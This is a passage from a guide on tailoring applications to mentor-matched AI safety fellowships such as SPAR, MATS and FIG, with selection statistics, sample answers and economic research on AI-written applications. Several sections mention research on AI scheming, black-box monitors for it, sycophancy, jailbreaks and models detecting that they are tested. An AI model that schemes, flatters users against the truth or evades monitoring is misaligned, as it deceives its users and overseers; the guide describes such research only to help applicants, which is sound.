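# Tailoring AI safety fellowship applications to a mentor's prior work and posted project

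## How mentor-matched programs choose their fellows

AI safety fellowships are short research programs for people who want to work on making advanced AI systems safe, or on the policies that should govern them. Many are mentor-matched, meaning that people apply to work under a particular researcher or small group of researchers, who largely decide whom to take. Three well-known examples are SPAR, MATS and the Future Impact Group (FIG) fellowship. Applicants to all three have to decide how far to tailor an application to one mentor's papers, current research agenda and advertised project. Some advisers favor extensive tailoring, including naming the first experiments one would run. Others think selection depends almost entirely on skills and past work, and that applicants' time is better spent on those. The answer depends partly on who reads which part of the application, and when.

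### The three programs

SPAR, the Supervised Program for Alignment Research, is a three-month, part-time remote program that pairs mentees with mentors who want help with their own projects. Its Spring 2026 round, from February 16 to May 16, offered more than 130 projects in technical safety, governance, security and, for the first time, biosecurity. Most needed 5 to 20 hours a week. Undergraduates and working professionals can both apply, and many successful mentees had never done research before. SPAR tells prospective mentors that a project can apply for up to $30,000 for computing and other research expenses, but it advertises neither a stipend nor a fee for mentees. A mentee working ten hours a week would spend roughly 130 hours on a project over the round.

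MATS (Machine Alignment, Transparency and Security, formerly ML Alignment & Theory Scholars) asks much more of its fellows and pays them for it. Fellows work 40 hours a week for 12 weeks, normally in person in Berkeley or London. For the Winter 2027 cohort (January 19 to April 10, 2027), MATS's *Frequently asked questions* lists a stipend of $1,600 a week, or $19,200 in all, plus travel, housing, office space and weekday meals. MATS also offers technical fellows up to $16,000 a month for computing. Fellows meet their mentors for at least an hour a week. Some stay on for another 6 or 12 months, and in recent cohorts about 80% of those who applied for this extension got it.

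FIG's fellowship is part-time and remote-first and lasts 12 weeks. Fellows work as research associates under "project leads," who act as mentors, on AI policy, philosophy for AI safety and the possible sentience of AI systems. The weekly hours seem to have increased. FIG's *Our Fellowship* lists 5 to 10 hours a week for Spring 2025, the listing *FIG Winter 2025 Fellowship* gives eight or more, and *FIG Fellowship with Yoshua Bengio*, for a round with a February 2026 deadline, gives about ten or more. That last round had only three projects, all with Bengio, a Turing Award winner. Most projects are unpaid, but one Spring 2025 project, writing memos for the donors of Longview Philanthropy, paid £30–50 an hour, according to FIG.

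### What a mentor posts

In SPAR and FIG, applicants choose among posted projects, which are mentors' descriptions of the work a fellow would do, usually with the skills needed and often with questions for applicants. For example, in Spring 2025 FIG posted a project for Lewis Hammond of the Cooperative AI Foundation on how to tell threats from offers. Hammond explained that much of the theory already existed and that "what remains is to validate that theory with some carefully designed experiments." He wanted someone who had run experiments on large language models (LLMs) or on multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which several AI agents learn by reward in a shared environment. He also wanted the fellow to know some game theory and work fairly independently, and he was aiming for a conference paper. An application that proposed a new theory of coercion, even a good one, would have missed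 the point of the project.

Not every posting specifies the work this closely. In the same round, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety had no specific project in mind and wanted people who had taken several deep learning courses and had already co-authored a conference paper. Markus Anderljung of the governance institute GovAI linked to a list of topics, let the fellow choose the output, and said that the more detail applicants gave about the output and how they would produce it, the better. The three postings therefore call for quite different applications, and advice such as "always propose a plan" would suit Anderljung's far better than Hendrycks's.

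MATS has seven tracks, or broad research areas: Empirical, Theory, Strategy & Forecasting, Policy & Governance, Systems Security, Biosecurity, and Founding & Field-Building. Each track contains several streams, each made up of one or more mentors and the research agenda they share. Applicants apply to streams rather than single projects.

Stream descriptions therefore tend to have more detail about the kind of fellow wanted than about the task. For one London stream, MATS lists essential requirements that include mathematical maturity and skill at communicating about technical topics. The one preferred trait is an "ability to do productive research in the absence of formal problem statements." The mentor later discusses a few projects with each fellow and gives the fellow time to try them. According to MATS, fellows with the Alignment Research Center, a theory group, also choose a project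 in conversation after they arrive. Streams like these have no posted project, so applicants can tailor their applications only to the research agenda.

### SPAR: one reader from start to finish

SPAR's process is the simplest of the three. A mentor submits a project proposal, SPAR publishes it, and mentees apply to as many projects as they like. The application form has general questions about background and interests, plus questions specific to each project. SPAR promises prospective mentors control over every decision, "from what to ask in the application to which mentees to accept." A mentor may accept several mentees or none.

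SPAR's *Advice for applying* confirms that mentors, not SPAR's staff, draw up the shortlists. They judge each project application independently, so a rejection from one mentor doesn't affect another's decision. Mentors also read applications as they come in. The Spring 2026 deadline was January 14, but SPAR warned that popular projects fill up fast, so polishing an application until the last evening is riskier than it looks.

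Mentors read every part of a SPAR application, so tailoring can in principle help anywhere in it. It is less useful in the general answers, which are the wrong place to declare devotion to one mentor's agenda because several mentors presumably read them. SPAR advises applicants to name concrete tools, models and papers in those answers so that mentors can see what they know.

### MATS: the mentor reads late

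In MATS an application passes through other hands first. The description that MATS gives of the Winter 2027 round runs as follows.

1. **General application** (August 18 to September 6, 2026). Applicants picked one or more tracks and described their background. They wrote two long answers of about 200 to 600 words each, and for some tracks one to three further short ones. They sat a 20-minute test of numerical, probabilistic and spatial reasoning and named two references.
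2. **Central evaluation** (September). Applicants to the Empirical track who got through took one or two standardized assessments, of technical implementation and of research taste, meaning judgment about which questions are worth pursuing and which experiment to run next. The coding assessment alone takes three to five hours. Applicants to the other six tracks skipped this step.
3. **Stream selection.** Those still in the running applied to particular streams, ranked them, and answered questions the streams had set. Most questions want short answers, though some streams ask for a longer research proposal. There is no cap on the number of streams.
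4. **Mentor review** (October to early November). Mentors read the applications to their own streams, often held interviews or set work tests (tasks resembling the work of the fellowship), and ranked the people they wanted.
5. **Matching.** MATS combined the mentors' rankings with the applicants' and sent each successful applicant a single offer, in early to mid-November.

After the first stage, staff contact references for selected candidates only. Applicants may not use an LLM to write any part of the application unless a particular form or test allows it, and MATS may disqualify those who do. One mentor, Neel Nanda, has run a separate, earlier process, which *Neel Nanda's MATS Summer 2026 Applications Open!* (2025) describes.

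Mentors therefore get involved only after stream selection. Even two well-written paragraphs on a mentor's latest paper are almost wasted in the general application because, by MATS's account, no mentor has looked at anything by that point. The general application should contain material that a reader with no stake in any one agenda can assess. MATS names some of it: familiarity with the ways AI could cause catastrophe, real commitment to reducing that risk, and evidence of learning quickly and producing research. Discussion of a mentor's agenda belongs in the stream answers.

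Mentors may be able to see both parts of an application, though. According to MATS's *Neel Nanda stream applications due August 29*, mentors in a 2025 round judged candidates mainly on the answers to their own stream but could also see other application materials. If that still holds, a mentor could read a general application that names a different mentor as the applicant's only reason for applying.

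This central filter is recent. An unsigned analysis of selection data from May 2026, which appears to come from inside MATS (2026) but which MATS has not publicly confirmed, calls Summer 2026 the first cohort with centralized review. Before that, each stream had reviewed its own applicants. In that round, by this account, LLMs did the grading in both of the first two stages, and mentors entered at the third. For the Empirical track the second stage produced a composite score:

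composite = 0.50 × research skills + 0.35 × technical execution + 0.15 × soft skills

Technical execution combined machine-learning engineering, software engineering and mathematics. The research-skills part was multiplied by 1.0 if the applicant's experience was directly relevant to the streams they were interested in, 0.85 if it was adjacent and 0.6 if it was distant. Someone with full marks on everything would have scored 1.0 with directly relevant experience and 0.8 with distant experience (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.35 + 0.15).

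So fit with a mentor's field could count before any mentor read the application, but only through the applicant's past work. The writing could help only by making relevant experience easy to recognize. It isn't clear whether the same scoring carried over to Winter 2027, because the public description doesn't specify who or what grades the general application.

MATS applications for Summer 2027, which runs from June 1 to August 20, open on December 17, 2026. MATS has not yet set out the stages for that round. The process changed a lot during 2026, so applicants should check who will read each part of the application before they start writing. SPAR has tended to open applications at the same time of year. According to SPAR, mentee applications for Spring 2026 opened on December 17, 2025.

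### FIG: an interview with the project lead

FIG has published less about its selection. In Spring 2025, applications were open from February 13 to March 8, and FIG encouraged early submission because it reviewed them on a rolling basis. FIG and the project lead interviewed the remaining applicants in late March, and decisions followed in April. FIG does not say who reads the written application first or what the current form contains. The project lead is involved by the interview at the latest, so an applicant should be ready by then to discuss that lead's project in detail.

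### How many people compete

Competition at SPAR varies widely by project. In Fall 2025 the most popular project drew 249 applications and the least popular five, according to figures SPAR was still showing applicants during the Spring 2026 round. SPAR had announced plans to take more than 200 mentees across 80-odd projects that fall, or about two and a half per project. If the most popular mentor took three people, that project accepted roughly 1% of its applicants. A mentor with five applicants who wanted two or three would have turned away about half. At least at these extremes, the choice of project could therefore affect an applicant's chances more than any plausible improvement in the writing. SPAR marks less popular projects with a "Fewer applications" badge, but says the badge itself attracts applicants.

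MATS says it selects about 4–7% of applicants overall. The unsigned analysis reports about 2,200 applicants and about 120 offers for Summer 2026, a rate of just over 5%, which is within that range. Most rejected applicants were eliminated before mentors were involved. *Part B — 10.0 process & design questions*, a page of the same analysis, shows that the second stage eliminated about 60% of those who passed the first. Mentors ranked 189 people, 8.6% of all applicants.

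The odds for applicants who reached a mentor are harder to determine because the analysis gives inconsistent counts of them. Its summary gives about 600, which may cover only the Empirical track, while another page, *B2 — Stream–applicant matching*, gives 1,059. About one in nine of these applicants received an offer if the larger count is right, and one in five if the smaller is. Either way, their chances were still poor, but at least twice as good as at the start.

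They also differed by field. *A6 — Per-stream-cluster attribute profiles* groups the Summer 2026 streams by subject. In interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a trained model, 604 people applied to at least one of eight streams, and mentors ranked 41 of them. The 13 streams on controlling and overseeing AI systems had 627 applicants, and mentors ranked 59 of them.

Even admitted applicants often didn't get their first-choice mentor. Of the 108 people who accepted a Summer 2026 offer, 66 joined one of their top three streams, including 40 who joined their first choice. Another 24 joined a stream they had ranked fourth or lower, and 18 joined one they had not ranked, often because they had submitted no list. An applicant who put all their effort into their first-choice stream and rushed the rest would have neglected the applications through which a good share of that cohort got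 in.

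## The case for tailoring closely, and how to do it

A mentor with two or three places has to guess which applicants will make progress on a particular project in about three months. A bad guess wastes the mentor's time, and SPAR mentors supervise for 2 to 10 hours a week, or roughly 25 to 130 hours over a round. They don't have to accept anyone, so an applicant has to be worth that time as well as better than the other applicants.

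The usual application data are weak evidence for this guess. The unsigned analysis of MATS selection compared fellows' applications with the ratings their mentors later gave them. In three cohorts before Summer 2026, application data accounted for 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in those ratings. The figures cover only admitted applicants, who probably resembled one another more than applicants in general do.

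A specific answer to a project question is more direct evidence of how an applicant would work than a resume is. To write one, an applicant has to choose a question, design a test and work out what the results would mean. A fellow does the same in the first weeks of a project, so the mentor sees a small sample of that work. A resume shows only that the applicant did well at something else, with an unknown amount of help. This is the main argument for close tailoring and a good one, although a written plan can't show whether the applicant will get the code to run.

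Mentors may also look for things the central scoring misses. *D2 — How consistent are streams with the central composite?*, another page of the unsigned analysis, compares the central scores from Summer 2026 with the order in which 25 streams ranked their applicants. The correlation ranged from +0.88 to −0.60 and was negative for seven streams. Those mentors may have been responding to stream answers, interviews or work tests, all of which came after the central score. They may also have been ranking more or less at random. All but four streams ranked ten people or fewer, so chance alone could produce some large differences.

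### What a good answer contains

SPAR tells applicants to answer every part of a project question, back their answers with evidence, and explain both what their approach is and why it would work. Applicants who describe an experiment should give its rationale, the data they expect, how they would interpret the data, and how the findings would advance AI safety. The expected data are easy to leave out but probably the most revealing part, because it is hard to predict what the data will look like without thinking the experiment through.

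Written answers can also determine what an interview covers. In *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results*, the blogger yeedrag (2025) describes interviews with two SPAR mentors for Fall 2025, both of whom concentrated on the project and the written answers. Later, in an interview for Astra, a fellowship at the Constellation research center, a Google DeepMind researcher brought up a research proposal from the application that yeedrag had barely thought about since submitting it. Astra made an offer anyway, but applicants should keep a copy of everything they submit and reread it before an interview.

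In MATS's Autumn 2026 round, the OpenAI safety team's stream accepted an applicant with no machine-learning experience on their resume, which should encourage others without the obvious background. The applicant had just finished a degree in mathematics and computer science, and their research was in mathematics and automated planning, where programs work out sequences of actions. They scored 435 out of 600 on the coding test, which they thought was near the bottom of the range. The interview gave them the impression that their essay was the main reason they had been invited to interview.

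The essay described a research project in detail. The applicant named the models and evaluations they would use and explained how intermediate results would influence their thinking, so a mentor could see how the applicant would make decisions during the project.

It is only one case, and the applicant was guessing at the interviewer's reasons. They had also prepared a presentation for the interview that went well and may have mattered more to the final offer. They already had three papers as first or co-first author and a software internship at a well-known technology company. Eight other streams turned them down, although they wrote about 4,500 words across the nine applications.

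### Start with the posting

Before writing, an applicant should use the posting to identify the skills the mentor requires, how the mentor and fellow will divide the work, and which question is still open.

The MATS page *Marius Hobbhahn* is a good one to practice on. Hobbhahn runs Apollo Research, which studies scheming (when an AI system covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend). His London stream builds black-box monitors, which look for scheming in another model's visible behavior without access to its internals. The page doesn't list its round, so applicants should check that it is current.

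Hobbhahn wants practical skills: prompting, fine-tuning, building simple agents out of LLMs, and producing datasets, including synthetic ones. He warns that generating the data takes a lot of work at the start. He has already chosen the project and will supervise nothing else. He expects fellows to spend 20% of their time on conceptual work and 80% on building and running experiments, so an application that is mostly a theory of machine deception would emphasize the smaller part of the job.

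The open question is harder to find, because Hobbhahn lists research directions: fine-tuning monitors, improving them through adversarial training, a "science of monitoring," and harder datasets. An applicant has to turn one of these into a testable question, such as whether a monitor fine-tuned on synthetic examples of scheming in coding tasks still catches scheming when the model is managing a company's email.

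Other mentors leave more of the project open. In the Autumn 2026 round of MATS, the mentors of a stream on cybersecurity benchmarks assigned the direction and left the tactics to the fellows. A stream on physical defenses against engineered pathogens offered a short list of projects. Anthropic's mentors pitched projects at the start of the program. Fellows could also pitch their own, and had about a week to try projects before stating their preferences. One biosecurity mentor gave fellows wide latitude to choose, subject to agreement. The more a mentor has already decided, the less of the project an applicant should try to redesign.

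Some postings mix the two approaches. MATS's *Neev Parikh* page lists three fairly definite projects and five looser ones. For the looser ones, Parikh, who works at the AI evaluation organization METR, expects fellows to write "well-scoped project proposals, with realistic planned milestones and deliverables," and wants evidence that they have done this successfully before. Applicants should therefore include a schedule if they pick a looser project, but can go straight to the experiment if they pick a definite one.

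### Read for the claim, the method and the weakness

The next step is to find the mentor's latest statement of interests, since papers can lag well behind what a mentor currently wants to work on. It may be in the posting itself, a document it links to or a recent blog post. Hobbhahn, for instance, writes that an earlier stream had great initial success with black-box monitors and that his team has made substantial progress since. An applicant who had read only older work might propose to show that such monitors can work, which he already believes.

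Then the applicant should read one or two papers close to the posted project, carefully enough to state the main claim, how the researchers tested it, and a weakness they left unresolved. Advisers disagree about how much more reading is worthwhile.

Sometimes the mentor points out the weakness. METR measures a model's time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time, based on how long the task takes a skilled human. Parikh notes that METR plots these horizons against release dates, and suggests relating them to "effective compute" instead, meaning the computing power used in training, adjusted for improvements in algorithms. An applicant who read METR's paper could propose reusing its method with effective compute in place of release date. The first difficulty is that companies often don't disclose how much computing power they used, so the applicant could also explain how they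 would estimate it.

SPAR mentors sometimes name the earlier work in the posting. For Spring 2026, SPAR listed a project by David Demitri Africa of the UK AI Security Institute on reducing jailbreaks (prompts that defeat a model's safety training) and sycophancy (a chatbot's tendency to agree with users at the expense of the truth). Africa cited researchers who had trained models to be more consistent with themselves, in either their outputs or their internal activations. He proposed enforcing consistency in attention (how much weight the model gives to different parts of the text) instead, but only briefly explained why he expected this to work better. An applicant could usefully describe a result that would show it does, such as less sycophancy than with the older methods on the same prompts, with no loss of accuracy.

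Recent papers should be an especially good guide for applicants to junior SPAR mentors, because SPAR asks prospective mentors who are junior graduate students or MATS fellows to propose projects close to their existing research.

### Connect one piece of past work

Applicants should next choose one piece of their own work and say what they learned from it that the project needs. According to MATS, the strongest candidates have a track record of research or competence relevant to their chosen stream.

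The Summer 2026 data fit this. *A3 — Are the composite weights right?*, from the same unsigned analysis, covers 480 applicants who reached the stream stage in the Empirical track, 65 of whom were ranked by at least one stream. Of five scores, the best predictor of being ranked was research skill adjusted for its relevance to the applicant's chosen streams. In a statistical model fitted to the results, this score had 57% of the total weight, mathematics had 23%, and machine-learning engineering had none.

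These scores measured experience, not writing, but relevant experience may fill only one line of a crowded resume, and a mentor could easily miss it.

The best piece of work to lead with depends on the field. In the MATS data, mathematics and relevant research skill were by far the strongest predictors of being ranked in interpretability, while software engineering and soft skills predicted this best in control and oversight. Relevant research skill made little difference for streams that evaluate dangerous capabilities. These patterns are only a rough guide because they rest on a few dozen ranked people in each field. But an applicant with a published proof and a well-tested codebase might reasonably lead with the proof for an interpretability stream and the codebase for a control stream.

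### Propose first steps

The answer should end with what the applicant would do in the first two or three weeks and at least one result that would change the plan. No result could change a plan to "review the literature, run experiments and write up the findings". The steps needn't be a new research idea, at least where the mentor has already defined the project, but they should be small enough to finish. A SPAR mentee working ten hours a week has only 20 to 30 hours in that time, and some of it will be spent getting the code to run.

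### An invented example

Suppose a mentor posts a project on sycophancy. (The mentor, the paper and both answers below are invented.) The mentor's earlier paper showed that chatbots often agree with a user who states a wrong answer, but it tested only single replies. The mentor now wants to know whether agreement grows over a conversation, and asks applicants how they would begin. A generic answer might read:

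> Your work on sycophancy fascinated me, and I believe sycophancy is one of the most important problems in AI safety. I have strong Python skills and extensive experience with language models. I would start with a literature review, then design experiments across several models and analyze the results. I learn fast and would be excited to contribute.

With the word "sycophancy" replaced, this could go to almost any mentor in the program. A tailored answer might read:

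> Your paper measured agreement in single replies. If agreement rises over a conversation, the cause could be the user repeating the wrong answer, or just the length of the conversation. I would try to separate these first. I'd take 400 questions that the model gets right when nobody pushes it, since 100 could easily miss a five-point rise. I'd ask every question in three versions, with the user stating a wrong answer in the first message, as you did; only in the fifth, after four messages about other things; or in all five. I expect agreement to start near 60% and to rise mostly with repetition. If a single late mention raises it just as much, I'd drop repetition and vary the length instead. I'd also ask the questions neutrally after four unrelated messages, in case the model has become less accurate. In a course project, my automatic grader mislabeled about one answer in ten, so I would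 check 50 gradings by hand before trusting the results.

The second answer covers each step of the method. It starts from what the paper left untested and keeps the paper's setup as a baseline, so the mentor could compare the new results with the old ones. The course project is minor, but it taught the applicant something they would need for this experiment. The mentor might think five messages are too few or the 60% guess is wrong, and either objection would give them something specific to discuss in an interview.

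The choice of 400 questions comes from a short calculation. If the model agrees with a proportion *p* of *n* questions, the standard error, a measure of how far the result is likely to stray by chance, is:

standard error = √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

At an agreement rate of 60%, the standard error is about 4.9 percentage points with 100 questions and about 2.4 with 400. A 100-question test could therefore easily miss a five-point rise, which is only about one standard error.

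The applicant is comparing two rates, each with its own error. With different questions in each version, the standard error of the difference would be about 6.9 points for 100 questions per version and 3.5 for 400, so even the larger test would be shaky. Using the same questions in both versions reduces the error, because the only noise then comes from questions on which the model's behavior changes. If the model switches to agreeing on 10% of questions and away from agreeing on 5%, the standard error of that five-point rise is about 3.8 points with 100 questions and 1.9 with 400. The applicant doesn't have to include this algebra in the application but should be ready to explain it in an interview.

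### A governance example

The same method works for policy research. In Spring 2025, FIG posted a project for Markus Anderljung on whether AI models and products were reaching the UK and EU later than the US, or not at all, and why. Anderljung wanted a fellow who could track release dates across regions, separate speculation from fact, and weigh competing explanations, from legal barriers to strategic lobbying. He also wanted recommendations for regulators.

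Part of the fellow's job was to find out whether AI regulation was causing the delays. An applicant who proposed comparing the EU's AI Act with British and American policy and then interviewing some experts would have been assuming that it was.

A better first step would have been a table of, say, 40 model releases, recording when each became available in the US, the UK and the EU, what reason the company gave for any delay, and how good the source was. The UK kept its own version of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, after leaving the EU, but the AI Act doesn't apply there. Delays in both the UK and the EU would therefore point toward privacy law, and delays in the EU alone toward the AI Act or some other EU rule, though a company might treat all of Europe as one market. The applicant could then commit to setting the AI Act aside and spending the remaining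 weeks on privacy regulators if most of the documented delays involve data protection.

*Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* (2026), by GovAI researchers, later answered much the same question, whether or not it grew out of the FIG project. It covers 375 releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. *GDPR — not AI Act — delayed release of frontier AI in Europe* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that 11% of the models reached the EU late or never, compared with 7% in the UK. The GDPR accounted for most of the regulatory delays, and the researchers found no strong evidence that the AI Act caused any in that period. John Lidiard, one of the researchers, told Euronews (2026) that policymakers should consider delays when designing AI-related regulation.

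A fellow who had committed all 12 weeks to the AI Act would therefore probably have studied the wrong law. At a rate of 11%, the 40-release table would also have contained only about four delays, too few to sort by cause. An applicant couldn't have known that rate in 2025, but they could have said what they would do if delays were rare, such as add every delay reported in the press and analyze those cases separately.

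## The case for putting skills and past work first

People who hold this view think mentors choose applicants for what they can do. They accept that mentors read the written answers, but think a well-tailored paragraph adds little to what a paper, a codebase or a work test already shows. A finished project can also go into every application, whereas a tailored answer is useful for only one.

The way mentors and fellows divide the work supports this. Neel Nanda, who leads the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, sees his main role as lending fellows his research taste. Choosing a good problem or spotting a flawed experiment takes years to learn but little time to do, so a mentor can do it for a fellow in a weekly meeting. The fellow has to write and debug the code alone, which takes up most of the week. Arthur Conmy, a former fellow of Nanda's who now mentors his own stream,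 says on MATS's *Arthur Conmy* page that he finds it easier to steer a project than to teach someone to execute quickly from scratch. An applicant whose main strength is a clever proposal therefore offers these mentors something they can largely supply themselves. The proposal would be more useful to a mentor who leaves the planning to the fellow, as Neev Parikh does with his looser projects.

Most of MATS's advice is about becoming a stronger candidate. MATS suggests joining a program such as SPAR, taking a technical boot camp such as ARENA, and publishing self-directed research, partly because public work helps applicants get strong references. For Winter 2027, MATS welcomed technical researchers with no machine-learning experience if they could demonstrate strong reasoning and research potential. It also routinely accepts people who have applied many times before, so a project that isn't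 ready for one deadline can still help with the next.

SPAR tells applicants to choose projects in which they already have strong experience. Its mentors often want something very specific, such as economics, technical writing or a particular programming language, and may turn down a brilliant applicant who lacks it. SPAR suggests searching the listings for keywords like "PyTorch" or "law". A lawyer who does this may find a project for which the application needs little tailoring, because their resume already covers most of what the mentor wants to know.

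### What a mentor sees in a few minutes

One mentor who has reviewed applications to MATS and to internships at the Center for Human-Compatible AI advises applicants to assume that readers will initially spend only a few minutes on their application. Reviewers skim more when answers are longer. Applicants can keep their answers dense or start each paragraph with a clear topic sentence. They can also put anything really important in both the resume and a written answer.

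At that speed, one clearly impressive project can matter a lot. Given a list of seven, this mentor would probably look closely at only one or two, which might not be the best ones. Applicants should therefore give most of the space to their strongest work and link to the code, since the mentor often assumes that resumes oversell projects. The README, the page that introduces a code repository, should explain what the project is and why it is impressive, and should include the main plot so that a reader sees at once that the applicant ran experiments. Applicants should also link to unpublished papers instead of writing "available on request", because this mentor is unlikely to request anything before seriously considering an offer.

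The mentor also warns against tailoring too narrowly. Applicants who describe a specific research idea should say how broad their interests are, because a mentor with a different project in mind may otherwise assume they wouldn't want it. The mentor still likes concrete ideas, which can show that an applicant knows the field, but considers all of these tips less important than having the right skills and clear evidence of them.

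### One applicant's results in 2024

An applicant to MATS's Summer 2024 cohort kept unusually detailed records. They predate MATS's central filter, but they show what mentors responded to when reading applications from the start.

That round had 40 mentors. The applicant answered the questions from 13 of them, and three of those 13 offered an interview, as did nine of the other 27. The 12 interviews led to five offers, which the applicant later learned was unusually high. One offer came from a mentor whose questions the applicant hadn't had time to answer.

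The written answers therefore don't seem to have helped much. Just under a quarter of the 13 mentors who set questions offered an interview, compared with a third of the other 27, even assuming the applicant applied to all of them. The comparison is rough because mentors who set questions may have been more selective, and two mentors asked for further written answers later.

In interviews, most of which lasted 15 to 30 minutes, mentors were most interested in two of the applicant's research projects, WMDP (a benchmark for testing whether a model has "unlearned" dangerous knowledge) and work at METR on how well AI systems act autonomously. They asked much less about the applicant's software engineering or survey paper on AI deception. The applicant concluded that machine-learning research close to a mentor's interests mattered much more than other experience.

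This is good evidence that applicants with strong, relevant resumes could get interviews without tailored answers. It is weaker evidence about applicants with thinner resumes, who can't count on a mentor overlooking a blank answer.

### Research as the application

Nanda's selection process relies on a research task rather than resumes or statements of interest. For the round that closed on August 29, 2025, he asked applicants to spend about 12 hours, and no more than 20, on an interpretability problem of their choice. They then sent him a write-up and an executive summary, for which they could take up to two more hours. His ideal application teaches him something new by proposing a hypothesis, gathering evidence for and against it, and explaining the results clearly.

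About 32 applicants would go on to a paid, five-week online trial, with three part-time weeks of preparation and then two full-time weeks of research in pairs. The eight or so with the best projects would then join the 12-week program, so Nanda would see two pieces of a person's research before agreeing to supervise a third.

*Neel Nanda's MATS Summer 2026 Applications Open!* gives the same numbers of places for the following round. The hours come from the August 2025 call and may have changed, so applicants should check the latest call.

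The task gives people without credentials a way to get accepted. Five of Nanda's eight fellows in Summer 2025 had little previous experience with mechanistic interpretability. He tries to judge potential as well as past achievements, though he admits the results are still very noisy.

However, it takes a lot of the applicant's time. The 2024 applicant spent 31 hours on the whole MATS process, including a dozen interviews, while Nanda's task could take 20 hours for a single mentor. But the work can help applicants even if Nanda doesn't take them. In Summer 2025, five people who didn't get past his trial phase found other MATS mentors as a result of taking part, and Conmy says he will interview people from the trial whom Nanda doesn't take.

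Applicants can still tailor an application to Nanda through their choice of problem, without discussing his papers. He accepts any work that shows strong research skill, but he is more excited by problems that match his current interests, and he provides a list of suggestions. According to MATS's *Neel Nanda* page, these interests include detecting deception, explaining why a model did something worrying, and stopping models from realizing that they are being tested.

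### When AI can do the tailoring

Signaling theory, which goes back to Michael Spence's work in the 1970s, gives a further reason to expect tailored writing to lose value. In this theory, an action that takes effort can reveal a hidden quality if it is easier for people who have that quality. A tailored letter can work this way if able, interested applicants find it easier to write. If an LLM can write one for anybody in seconds, the reader learns much less from it.

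Two groups of economists tested this on Freelancer.com, where employers post small jobs and freelancers send a price and a short written proposal. Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, studied about 61,000 coding jobs and 2.7 million applications from January 2021 to July 2024. They had an LLM give each proposal 0, 1 or 2 points on nine criteria. Five concerned tailoring, such as whether the freelancer understood the goal of the job, and four concerned general quality, such as clear English. The overall score ran from 0 to 18:

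score = (18/28) × (2 × tailoring points + general points)

If a proposal was almost identical to another by the same freelancer, it got no tailoring points.

Before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, a proposal score one standard deviation higher improved a freelancer's chances as much as cutting the price by $25.67. By the spring and summer of 2024, this had fallen to $14.85. Employers had good reason to care less about the score, because it no longer predicted whether a freelancer would finish the job with a five-star rating. Before ChatGPT, freelancers who spent longer on a proposal tended to score higher and were also more likely to earn that rating. Later, proposals written with the site's own AI tool averaged 11.9 points, compared with 5.2 for all proposals before ChatGPT, and those that took longer tended to score lower. Time spent on a proposal still predicted a five-star rating,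 but employers couldn't see it.

Galdin and Silbert also simulated a market in which written proposals conveyed nothing about ability. In the simulation, employers hired the most able fifth of freelancers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. This is an extreme case, since real employers in 2024 still gave tailoring some weight.

Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, looked more closely at the AI tool's April 2023 launch, using 5.8 million applications for web programming and internet marketing jobs. They measured tailoring by how many distinctive words a letter shared with the job post. In the November 2026 version of their paper, the link between tailoring and callbacks (private chats with the employer) fell by 52% after the launch, and the link with job offers disappeared. Employers gave more weight instead to freelancers' reputation scores, which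 became 22% more predictive of a callback.

The change also affected people who didn't use the tool. The link between tailoring and callbacks weakened by 36% for their letters, compared with 70% for letters written with the tool. Employers couldn't see who had used AI, so they seem to have trusted all tailored letters less. The link weakened by about 51% among employers who had hired on the site before, compared with about 29% among those who hadn't.

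These were small jobs, and in Galdin and Silbert's data freelancers spent only about a minute and a half on a typical proposal before ChatGPT. A high score showed little more than that the freelancer had read the post. A research plan with a predicted result can show much more. But the data end in 2023 and 2024, and AI has since become far better at both writing and designing experiments. AI safety mentors also know what LLMs can do, so they may be at least as skeptical as the experienced employers.

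Effort may still help applicants who use AI. Cui and colleagues found that freelancers who used the AI tool submitted over three quarters of their letters within a minute. When the same freelancer spent about three minutes longer on a letter, the chance of an offer was 0.29 percentage points higher, which is large relative to the average of 0.44%. They caution that freelancers may have spent longer on the jobs that suited them best.

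AI also doesn't have to make applications less informative. In the podcast episode *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, about a paper of the same name, the economist Bo Cowgill argues that AI can make applicants look more alike or make differences in skill easier to see, depending on the conditions. Differences seem more likely to become easier to see if the best applicants also get the most out of AI.

### Two rules on using AI

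That may be why MATS and Nanda have adopted such different rules. MATS's ban on AI-written text can protect the value of a good answer by ensuring that it takes effort to write, but only if MATS can enforce the ban. MATS said it monitored Winter 2027 applications for LLM use, but Cui and colleagues describe current detection tools as error-prone. If mentors suspect that some answers are AI-written and can't tell which, applicants who obey the rule will also lose out.

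In August 2025, Nanda strongly recommended using LLMs for his research task, including the writing, because he wanted to see how well applicants would do research with the tools they would really use. They were still responsible for the quality of their code and prose, and he warned that he would reject anything that read like careless AI output. This advice predates MATS's Winter 2027 rule, so applicants should check that the current version of the task still allows AI. Even if it does, that permission wouldn't extend to the rest of a MATS application.

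The argument that text is now easy to generate also weakens the skills-first view, because AI can produce a tidy codebase and a good README too. A link to code is therefore weaker evidence than it was a few years ago. A reference from someone who supervised the project is harder to fake, and so is a live conversation about why the applicant dropped one approach and tried another.

### Connecting the record to the project

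In the Summer 2025 round, MATS told applicants that evaluation depended mainly on their answers to mentors' questions and their "prior relevant research experience." Even a strong record may need explaining, because a mentor who reads for a few minutes may not work out why a project in another field is relevant. Some applicants have no obviously relevant work to show, like the mathematician who seems to have got an interview with OpenAI's stream in Autumn 2026 because of an essay.

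Suppose an applicant to Marius Hobbhahn's stream on monitoring AI systems for scheming has spent two years detecting payment fraud at a bank. "Built fraud-detection models" on a resume sounds like ordinary industry work. The applicant could instead write: "We had only 40 confirmed frauds, so I trained the detector on synthetic ones and tested it on the real ones. It missed half of them because my synthetic frauds were too obvious." Hobbhahn's fellows also have to build synthetic datasets and could easily make the same mistake. The applicant has shown relevant experience in two sentences, without praising Hobbhahn's papers.

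## Where the advice conflicts and what the evidence shows

Applicants have limited time, even if they want both a strong record and a well-tailored answer. In the Autumn 2026 round, applicants to MATS's Empirical track had about a week to finish two tests and all their stream answers. Former applicants disagree about how to use a week like that, and most generalize from their own results.

### How much of a mentor's work to read

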